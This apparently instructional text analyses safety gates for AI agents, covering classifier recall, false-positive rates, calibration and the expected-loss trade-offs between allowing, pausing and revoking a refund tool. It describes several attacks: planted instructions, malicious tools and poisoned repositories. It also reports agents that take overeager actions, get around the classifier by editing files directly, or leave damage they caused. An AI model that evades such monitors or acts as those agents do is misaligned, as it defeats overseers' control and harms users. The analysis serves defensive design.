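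In one task, the agent had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in the microwave without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When Jev proposed to examine the microwave for the third time, the larger model opened the door and took out the tomato. Jev then took over again and finished at step 34, whereas on its own it reached the limit of 100 steps.

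LoopRoute raised average success across seven larger models from 77.6% to 98.6% on household tasks, from 39% to 99.1% on finding things with a map, and from 54% to 84.1% on cooking games. When the repeated action was just forbidden, so that Jev had to take its next choice, success on the map tasks was 62%. As with block-and-revise, preventing the wrong action helps less if the agent can't find a better one.

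The researchers also compared takeovers of different lengths on 60 other tasks.

| Longest takeover | Tasks completed | Requests to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 52 | 899 |
| 2 actions | 53 | 833 |
| 3 actions | 50 | 910 |

The differences in success are too small to mean much, but the larger model stepped in 887 times with one action and 412 times with two. This resembles the rapid switching between robot controllers that a minimum takeover time prevents.

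Returning control without a test works here because, if Jev gets stuck again, the count triggers another takeover after a few wasted steps. In the cooking games, some mistakes can't be undone, since an agent can ruin an ingredient it needs. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action and 83 when it shared control with Jev. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev, usually with no repeated pattern beforehand. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a check before irreversible actions and returning control based on progress.

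A support agent could use a bounded takeover for work where mistakes are easy to correct. If it keeps searching for an order under the wrong name, a stronger model could choose the next two lookups and then hand back control. The refund tool should stay revoked until someone has cleared the attachment, because a single payment could cause harm before any count reached its limit.

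## When a semantic check is reliable enough to trigger a fallback

Code can rank Rule C's revocation against a pause, but a classifier decides whether Rule C fires. The gate won't revoke the refund tool if the classifier misses planted instructions, and it will revoke the tool unnecessarily if the classifier flags a harmless attachment. A developer therefore needs to know how often these mistakes happen and how much harm each does before letting the classifier trigger a fallback.

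### Why some rules need a judgement of meaning

Code can compare an amount with a limit, but it often can't tell whether a call does what the user wanted. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "clean". This deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. The right verdict also depends on the request, since another user might want those files deleted.

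*AgentBouncer* has a similar example. An agent that has to add a folder to the shell's search path needs to write to `~/.bashrc`, a file that runs whenever a shell starts. An agent updating a README doesn't need to write to that file, and an attacker could use such a write to plant code. A fixed rule for this file either breaks the first task or leaves the second exposed to that attack.

A fallback with a fixed response still depends on the accuracy of the semantic check that triggers it. If Rule C's revocation code works every time but the classifier catches 90% of attacks, the gate revokes the tool in only 90% of attacks. Claude Code's "hard denies" have the same limit. Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them, but the classifier still has to identify an action as belonging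 to that category.

Storing verdicts can spread a mistake to new requests. AgentBouncer's arbiter, the language model that judges system calls, can extend an approval from one file to a whole folder. In one run, it let a harmless command read a file under `/sys` and extended the approval to everything in that folder. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without a new check. Stored approvals account for 2 of the 36 attacks that succeeded in AgentBouncer's tests.

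### Where the errors come from

Many errors come from missing information. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that read the whole conversation, but had no information about the command's effects, blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Their system, CAPER, first runs the command in an isolated container and gives the approver a report of what changed. With this report, the approver blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%.

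Predicting the effects didn't have the same benefit. When a model predicted what the command would do, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The predictions led the approver to treat both versions as risky, and it could tell them apart only when it had the observed effects.

Giving a judge more text can also make it worse. Anthropic's classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when it was shown the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic now removes both, partly so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve its proposal. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job's number in a query or invented it.

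Ambiguous policy causes a different kind of error. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" may or may not want the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Rule C has the same problem, because a genuine invoice may say "please pay the account below". A better model can't resolve this ambiguity, so the developer has to specify in the policy whether such a request counts as planted instructions.

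Judges are also sensitive to wording, including that of their own prompts. Auto mode's classifier has two stages whose prompts differ only in the final instruction. In the first stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answer immediately, and it flags 8.5% of harmless calls. In the second, it is instructed to reason carefully and re-examines only the flagged calls, after which 0.4% of harmless calls remain blocked. Some of the improvement comes from the extra reasoning, but a developer who changes even one line of a judge's prompt should measure the judge's errors again.

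Attackers can write text to mislead the judge. In AgentBouncer's tests, attacks that included a justification in the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, versus 7.06% for attacks hidden in a tool or repository. Most of the successful attacks involved steps that weren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a sensitive file.

Planted text can also cause false alarms. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that many guard models, which are trained to detect unsafe content or actions, flag harmless tool calls once planted instructions appear in the conversation. Rule C's classifier might therefore flag a routine order lookup even though the agent ignored the attachment. An attacker could exploit this to keep the agent from working.

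A judge's errors matter most when the agent shares them. Suppose the agent falls for 10% of a set of attacks and the judge misses 10% of the same set. If their errors are independent, 1% of the attacks succeed, but if the judge misses exactly the attacks that fool the agent, 10% succeed, the same as with no judge. Using one model for both jobs, as in *The Verifier Tax*, makes shared errors more likely.

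An arbiter that uses the same model as the agent can still help if it has different evidence. AgentBouncer used one model for both in its main test and still stopped most attacks, because the arbiter could examine system calls that the agent never saw. But evidence alone isn't always enough. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent what its command changed and leaves it to undo any damage. The agent undid nothing in 36 of 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

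### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Let h be the share of actions that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

hr / (hr + (1 − h)f).

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a semantic check has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are right.

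Better recall barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the check caught every harmful action, 9% of its flags would be correct. Keeping recall at 90% but reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 47%. For a developer who wants flags to trigger a costly response, false positives are usually the first thing to reduce.

False alarms also add up over a run. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run of n actions has at least one false alarm is

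1 − (1 − f)^n.

At 1% per action, 63% of harmless 100-action runs are interrupted. At 0.4%, the share is 33%, and at 0.1% it is about 10%.

Treating false alarms as independent is a strong assumption, because an agent often repeats a command that the check misreads. Suppose a check raises 100 false alarms over 100 runs of 100 actions each, a false positive rate of 1% per action. These alarms interrupt every run if there is one in each, but only 5% of runs if they all fall in five runs.

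Published false-positive rates can therefore measure different things. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false positive if the check intervenes anywhere in it, while Anthropic counts individual tool calls. The same check could have a false-positive rate of 63% by the first method and 1% by the second.

### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode, and Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it independently.

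| Test | Attacker | Actions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary tool calls | None | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | None | 52 | 17% missed |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | Simulated | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Ambiguous requests, from Ji and colleagues | None | 160 | 70.3% of harmful actions missed, 31.9% of harmless ones blocked |

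The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

If those error rates held in traffic where 1 action in 1,000 was harmful, about 17% of blocked actions would be harmful. With the first stage alone, the figure would be about 1%. The second stage removes 95% of the false alarms but only about 11% of the correct flags, so it is worth the extra computation.

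Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's goal was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. The agents made 253 changes, 93 of which never reached the classifier because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without checking them. Including these, the system missed 81.0% of the harmful changes. When the expected command wasn't available, agents sometimes achieved the same effect by editing a file directly, which bypassed the classifier.

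Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to the different tasks and don't claim that Anthropic's figure is wrong. A developer should expect results closer to those of Ji and colleagues if users often give vague instructions than if they give precise ones. Their test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

Some of the changes followed a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public, reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

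Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09% on average, so the test mainly shows that the models resisted these attacks and provides little evidence about the classifier.

The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of such attacks, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. The attackers had also tuned their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the systems in the test. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suggests considering other attacks, such as a malicious software package that contains instructions.

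### Error rates for AgentBouncer and guard models

*AgentBouncer* reports results for 340 attacks, which pair each of 85 harmful goals with four delivery methods: instructions in the task, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine and a poisoned code repository. AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. The attackers didn't adapt their methods to the arbiter.

In 85 runs without an attack, the arbiter wrongly denied something during 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed. For example, the command `ls` may open a file to look up user names, and if the arbiter denies this, `ls` prints a number instead of the name and continues. Denials of this kind made up 79% of the false positives in the attack runs. The agent completed 72.94% of its tasks, about the same as without protection.

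A false positive rate of 3.42% is acceptable when a denial blocks only one system call, but it is far too high if each denial also revokes the agent's shell. Assuming independent errors, about half of harmless runs with 20 tool calls would then lose the shell.

AgentBouncer's flags were right 73% of the time in the attack runs. The published error rates imply that about 8% of tool calls in those runs were attacks. If 1 call in 1,000 were an attack, the same arbiter's flags would be right only about 3% of the time.

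A check with a low attack success rate can also block far too many harmless calls. The same paper tested Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier from Meta, on each tool call. Attacks succeeded 11.47% of the time, close to AgentBouncer's result. But Llama Guard blocked 71.57% of harmless calls in runs without an attack, and the agent completed only 1.18% of its tasks.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, found equally large differences among models that judge agent actions.

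| Model | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 98.8% | 73.5% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 96.4% | 57.7% |
| TS-Guard | 74.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model | 22.2% | 1.1% |

Even with TS-Guard, the most balanced of these, only about 1% of flags would be correct if 1 action in 1,000 were harmful. The verdicts can also be unstable. TS-Guard's flip rate was 8.6% on harmful actions and 0.7% on harmless ones. Models tended to be least stable on the type of action they judged least accurately.

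The researchers then trained their own guard, StepGuard, to balance the two kinds of error. With StepGuard, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads, and the agent completed 90.7% of its ordinary tasks. On AgentHarm, where users themselves ask for harmful things, StepGuard greatly reduced harmful behaviour but lowered completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the guard.

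A guard may also lose accuracy on a new kind of agent. *OSGuard* tested DeAction, a guard developed for another benchmark of computer-use agents. Of the actions DeAction flagged as unsafe, 82% were unsafe, but it caught only 21% of all unsafe actions.

A guard's error rate also depends on the point at which it runs. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe instructions when it checked what a robot perceived, and on 18.39% when it checked the robot's plan. Adding the camera image lowered false alarms for every guard model but also let more attacks through. A developer therefore has to measure a guard on the tools and tasks it will check, at the point where it will run.

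### Code, a model or both

Bhattarai and Vu argue that only code should decide which actions are authorised. They guarantee that no text from the model can make a denied action run, provided the code is correct and every call passes through it. This guarantee covers only authorisation, so an agent allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one. They accept that learned filters may reduce attacks, but don't count a lower attack rate as a security boundary.

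A deterministic check based on their design could replace Rule C. A trusted component labels every input with its source, and code checks the labels before acting. The gate could then pause every refund in a run that has read an attachment from outside the company. An attacker can't avoid this with clever wording, because the rule depends on where the text came from, not what it means. But it also pauses legitimate refunds, so if 30% of refund tickets have such attachments, people must review all of them.

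Microsoft takes a similar position in *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision record for its agent governance toolkit, which bars language models from the loop that allows or denies actions. Code gives reproducible results, runs in under a millisecond and doesn't depend on an outside model being available. Microsoft acknowledges that judgements about open text must then happen elsewhere, such as when people draft policies or review logs from a trial that doesn't block anything. A person might find planted instructions this way, but perhaps only after the $900 is gone.

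*AgentBouncer* argues the opposite for agents with open-ended work. Without the arbiter, the gate refused everything outside a preset list of 60 permissions. No attacks succeeded, but the gate blocked something in 45.71% of harmless tool calls, and the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. The agent couldn't write to the repository it was supposed to repair.

This is a weak test of what code can do, because a developer could easily have added permission for those writes. The AgentBouncer paper itself says that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. A support agent with three tools has much more predictable tasks than a coding agent with an unrestricted shell. But a coding agent will still need some actions that its developer hasn't anticipated.

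Structural checks can be accurate but address only some failures. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests whether agents choose the right tools, arguments and order of calls. Its structural guardrail had a false positive rate of 0.5% but recovered only 19.9% of failures.

Many systems therefore check actions with code first and a model afterwards. In Claude Code, for example, fixed permission rules run before the classifier. The security of this setup depends on whether the model can override the code. If the code's denials are final and the model can only add restrictions, Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee still holds for those denials, no matter how inaccurate the model is. If the model can approve actions the code would otherwise deny, an attacker can get those actions approved just by fooling the model.

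AgentBouncer's arbiter has the second kind of power. Adding it raised the task success rate from 8% to 73% and the attack success rate from zero to about 11%. A developer may reasonably accept this trade-off for reversible software work. For the refund, it is safer to let Rules A and B apply regardless of what the classifier finds, and to use Rule C only to add a revocation.

Fixed permissions can create gaps too. Auto mode's code allows edits inside a project before they reach the classifier, which explains some of the misses that Ji and colleagues found. A guarantee about denied actions does not cover actions that the code wrongly allows.

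### Matching the response to the probability of harm

The gate can estimate the probability of harm and choose the response with the lowest expected loss, rather than use one threshold for every fallback. Let p be the probability that a thief is behind the $900 refund.

- If the gate allows the refund, the company loses $900 when there is a thief, so the expected loss is 900p.
- If it pauses the refund, the review costs $2. Suppose the reviewer misses one theft in ten. The expected loss is 2 + 90p.
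- If it revokes the tool, the theft fails, but a false alarm costs $60 in staff time and delay. The expected loss is 60(1 − p).

Pausing is better than allowing when 2 + 90p < 900p, or p > 2/810 (about 0.25%). Revoking is better than pausing when 60(1 − p) < 2 + 90p, or p > 58/150 (about 39%).

| Probability of harm | Allow | Pause | Revoke | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.90 | $2.09 | $59.94 | Allow |
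| 1% | $9.00 | $2.90 | $59.40 | Pause |
| 8% | $72.00 | $9.20 | $55.20 | Pause |
| 50% | $450.00 | $47.00 | $30.00 | Revoke |

The gate should therefore pause even a refund that is probably legitimate, because a review costs much less than a theft. A flag that is right 8% of the time, as in the earlier example, justifies pausing the refund but not revoking the tool. With recall at 90% and 1 refund in 1,000 harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.14% before a flag alone justified revocation.

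Other evidence can justify revocation sooner. Suppose 5% of refunds to newly changed accounts are thefts, and the classifier has the same error rates on them. If it flags one, the probability of theft rises to about 83%, and the gate should revoke the tool. If it doesn't flag the refund, the probability is still about 0.5%, so the gate should pause under Rule B even though Rule C doesn't fire.

The thresholds also depend on how well the reviewer catches dangerous commands. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study missed about 86% of them, and there would be much less reason to pause for a reviewer who did no better.

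| Harmful refunds the reviewer misses | Range in which pausing is best |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25% to 39% |
| 50% | 0.44% to 11% |
| 86% | 1.6% to 6.9% |

If nobody is available to review, the gate should revoke the tool once p exceeds 6.25%, the point at which 900p = 60(1 − p). Below that, allowing the refund has the lower expected loss. A company that won't accept this risk can hold the money until morning, but the calculation then has to include the cost of the delay.

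These figures are for a gate that chooses only one response. If it both pauses the refund and revokes the tool, an honest customer can still get the money after a review. A mistaken revocation then does less damage, so revoking becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of harm.

### Why the score needs calibration

The calculation works only if p is close to the real probability. A score is calibrated if about 20% of the actions with a score of 0.2 turn out to be harmful, and likewise for other scores. If a score only ranks actions from safer to riskier, it can't show which score corresponds to the 39% threshold.

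A poorly calibrated score makes the gate trigger the wrong response. If the classifier outputs 0.1% when the real probability is 2%, the gate allows the refund at an expected loss of $18, when a pause would have cost $3.80. If it outputs 30% when the real probability is 60%, the gate pauses at a cost of $56, when revocation would have cost $24.

CAPER's approver gives a confidence with each verdict, and in one example it blocks a command with a confidence of 0.98. This is confidence in the verdict, so 0.98 on an approval would mean that harm was unlikely. To use these confidences as p, a developer must first convert them to probabilities of harm, then compare many of them with actual outcomes.

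Calibration on a benchmark doesn't carry over directly to real use, because benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of harmful actions than ordinary work does. Wu and colleagues used equal numbers of dangerous tasks and safe twins. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated on such a set and puts the chance that an action is harmful at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the odds become 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%. The gate should pause this action, but using the uncorrected score would make it revoke the tool.

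A developer can calibrate the score by running the classifier without letting it block anything and having people label a sample of the actions it scores. This takes the most work near the lower threshold. At a probability of 0.25%, 1 action in 400 is harmful, so people would have to label about 4,000 actions with similar scores to find ten harmful ones. The developer has to recalibrate after changing the model, its prompt or the information it receives.

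A threshold is easier to set from harmless examples alone, because this doesn't require a collection of attacks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) chose an alert threshold using 192 legitimate replies, then counted false alerts on another 192 and measured recall separately. This method controls the false positive rate but doesn't determine how many attacks the check will catch.

The sample also has to be large enough for the intended response. A check that raises no false alarms on 192 harmless examples could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the 0.14% needed for revocation, the developer would need about 2,100 harmless examples with no false alarms.

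### What calibration can promise under attack

Calibration is measured as an average over past cases, so it doesn't show that a score is right for a case chosen by an attacker. A score of 0.1% may be right for ordinary attachments but completely wrong for one that an attacker has rewritten until the classifier gives it that score. A few such attachments among thousands of ordinary ones would hardly change the average, so the score could still look well calibrated.

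Testing with attacks gives a better estimate, but only for the attacks in the test. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew about CAPER could make a tool behave harmlessly while it runs in the test container. The attacker could also split a harmful change across several innocent-looking commands. Their benchmarks include neither method, so recall against an attacker who uses one may be lower than they measured.

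False positive rates are more stable because an attacker doesn't control what honest customers write. But if the attacker can add text to an honest customer's run, for example through a shared document, a threshold based on clean conversations no longer predicts how often the classifier will interrupt harmless work.

How the gate responds to a flag also affects how many chances an attacker gets. Suppose a classifier misses 7% of attacks, and an attacker can try ten versions that the classifier judges independently. If the gate only blocks each flagged attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is about 52%. If the gate revokes the refund tool after the first flag, the attacker succeeds only if the classifier misses the first attempt, so the chance is 7%. The attacker could still open more tickets, so the gate also has to apply the revocation to new tickets for the same customer or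 account.

A developer can also limit the loss from a complete classifier failure by not letting a low score cancel Rule B's pause. If the thief finds wording that always scores zero, Rule C never fires, but Rule B still pauses the refund because the account is new. The thief then has to deceive a human reviewer. If the reviewer misses one theft in ten, the expected loss from that attempt is $90 plus the cost of the review, instead of the full $900.
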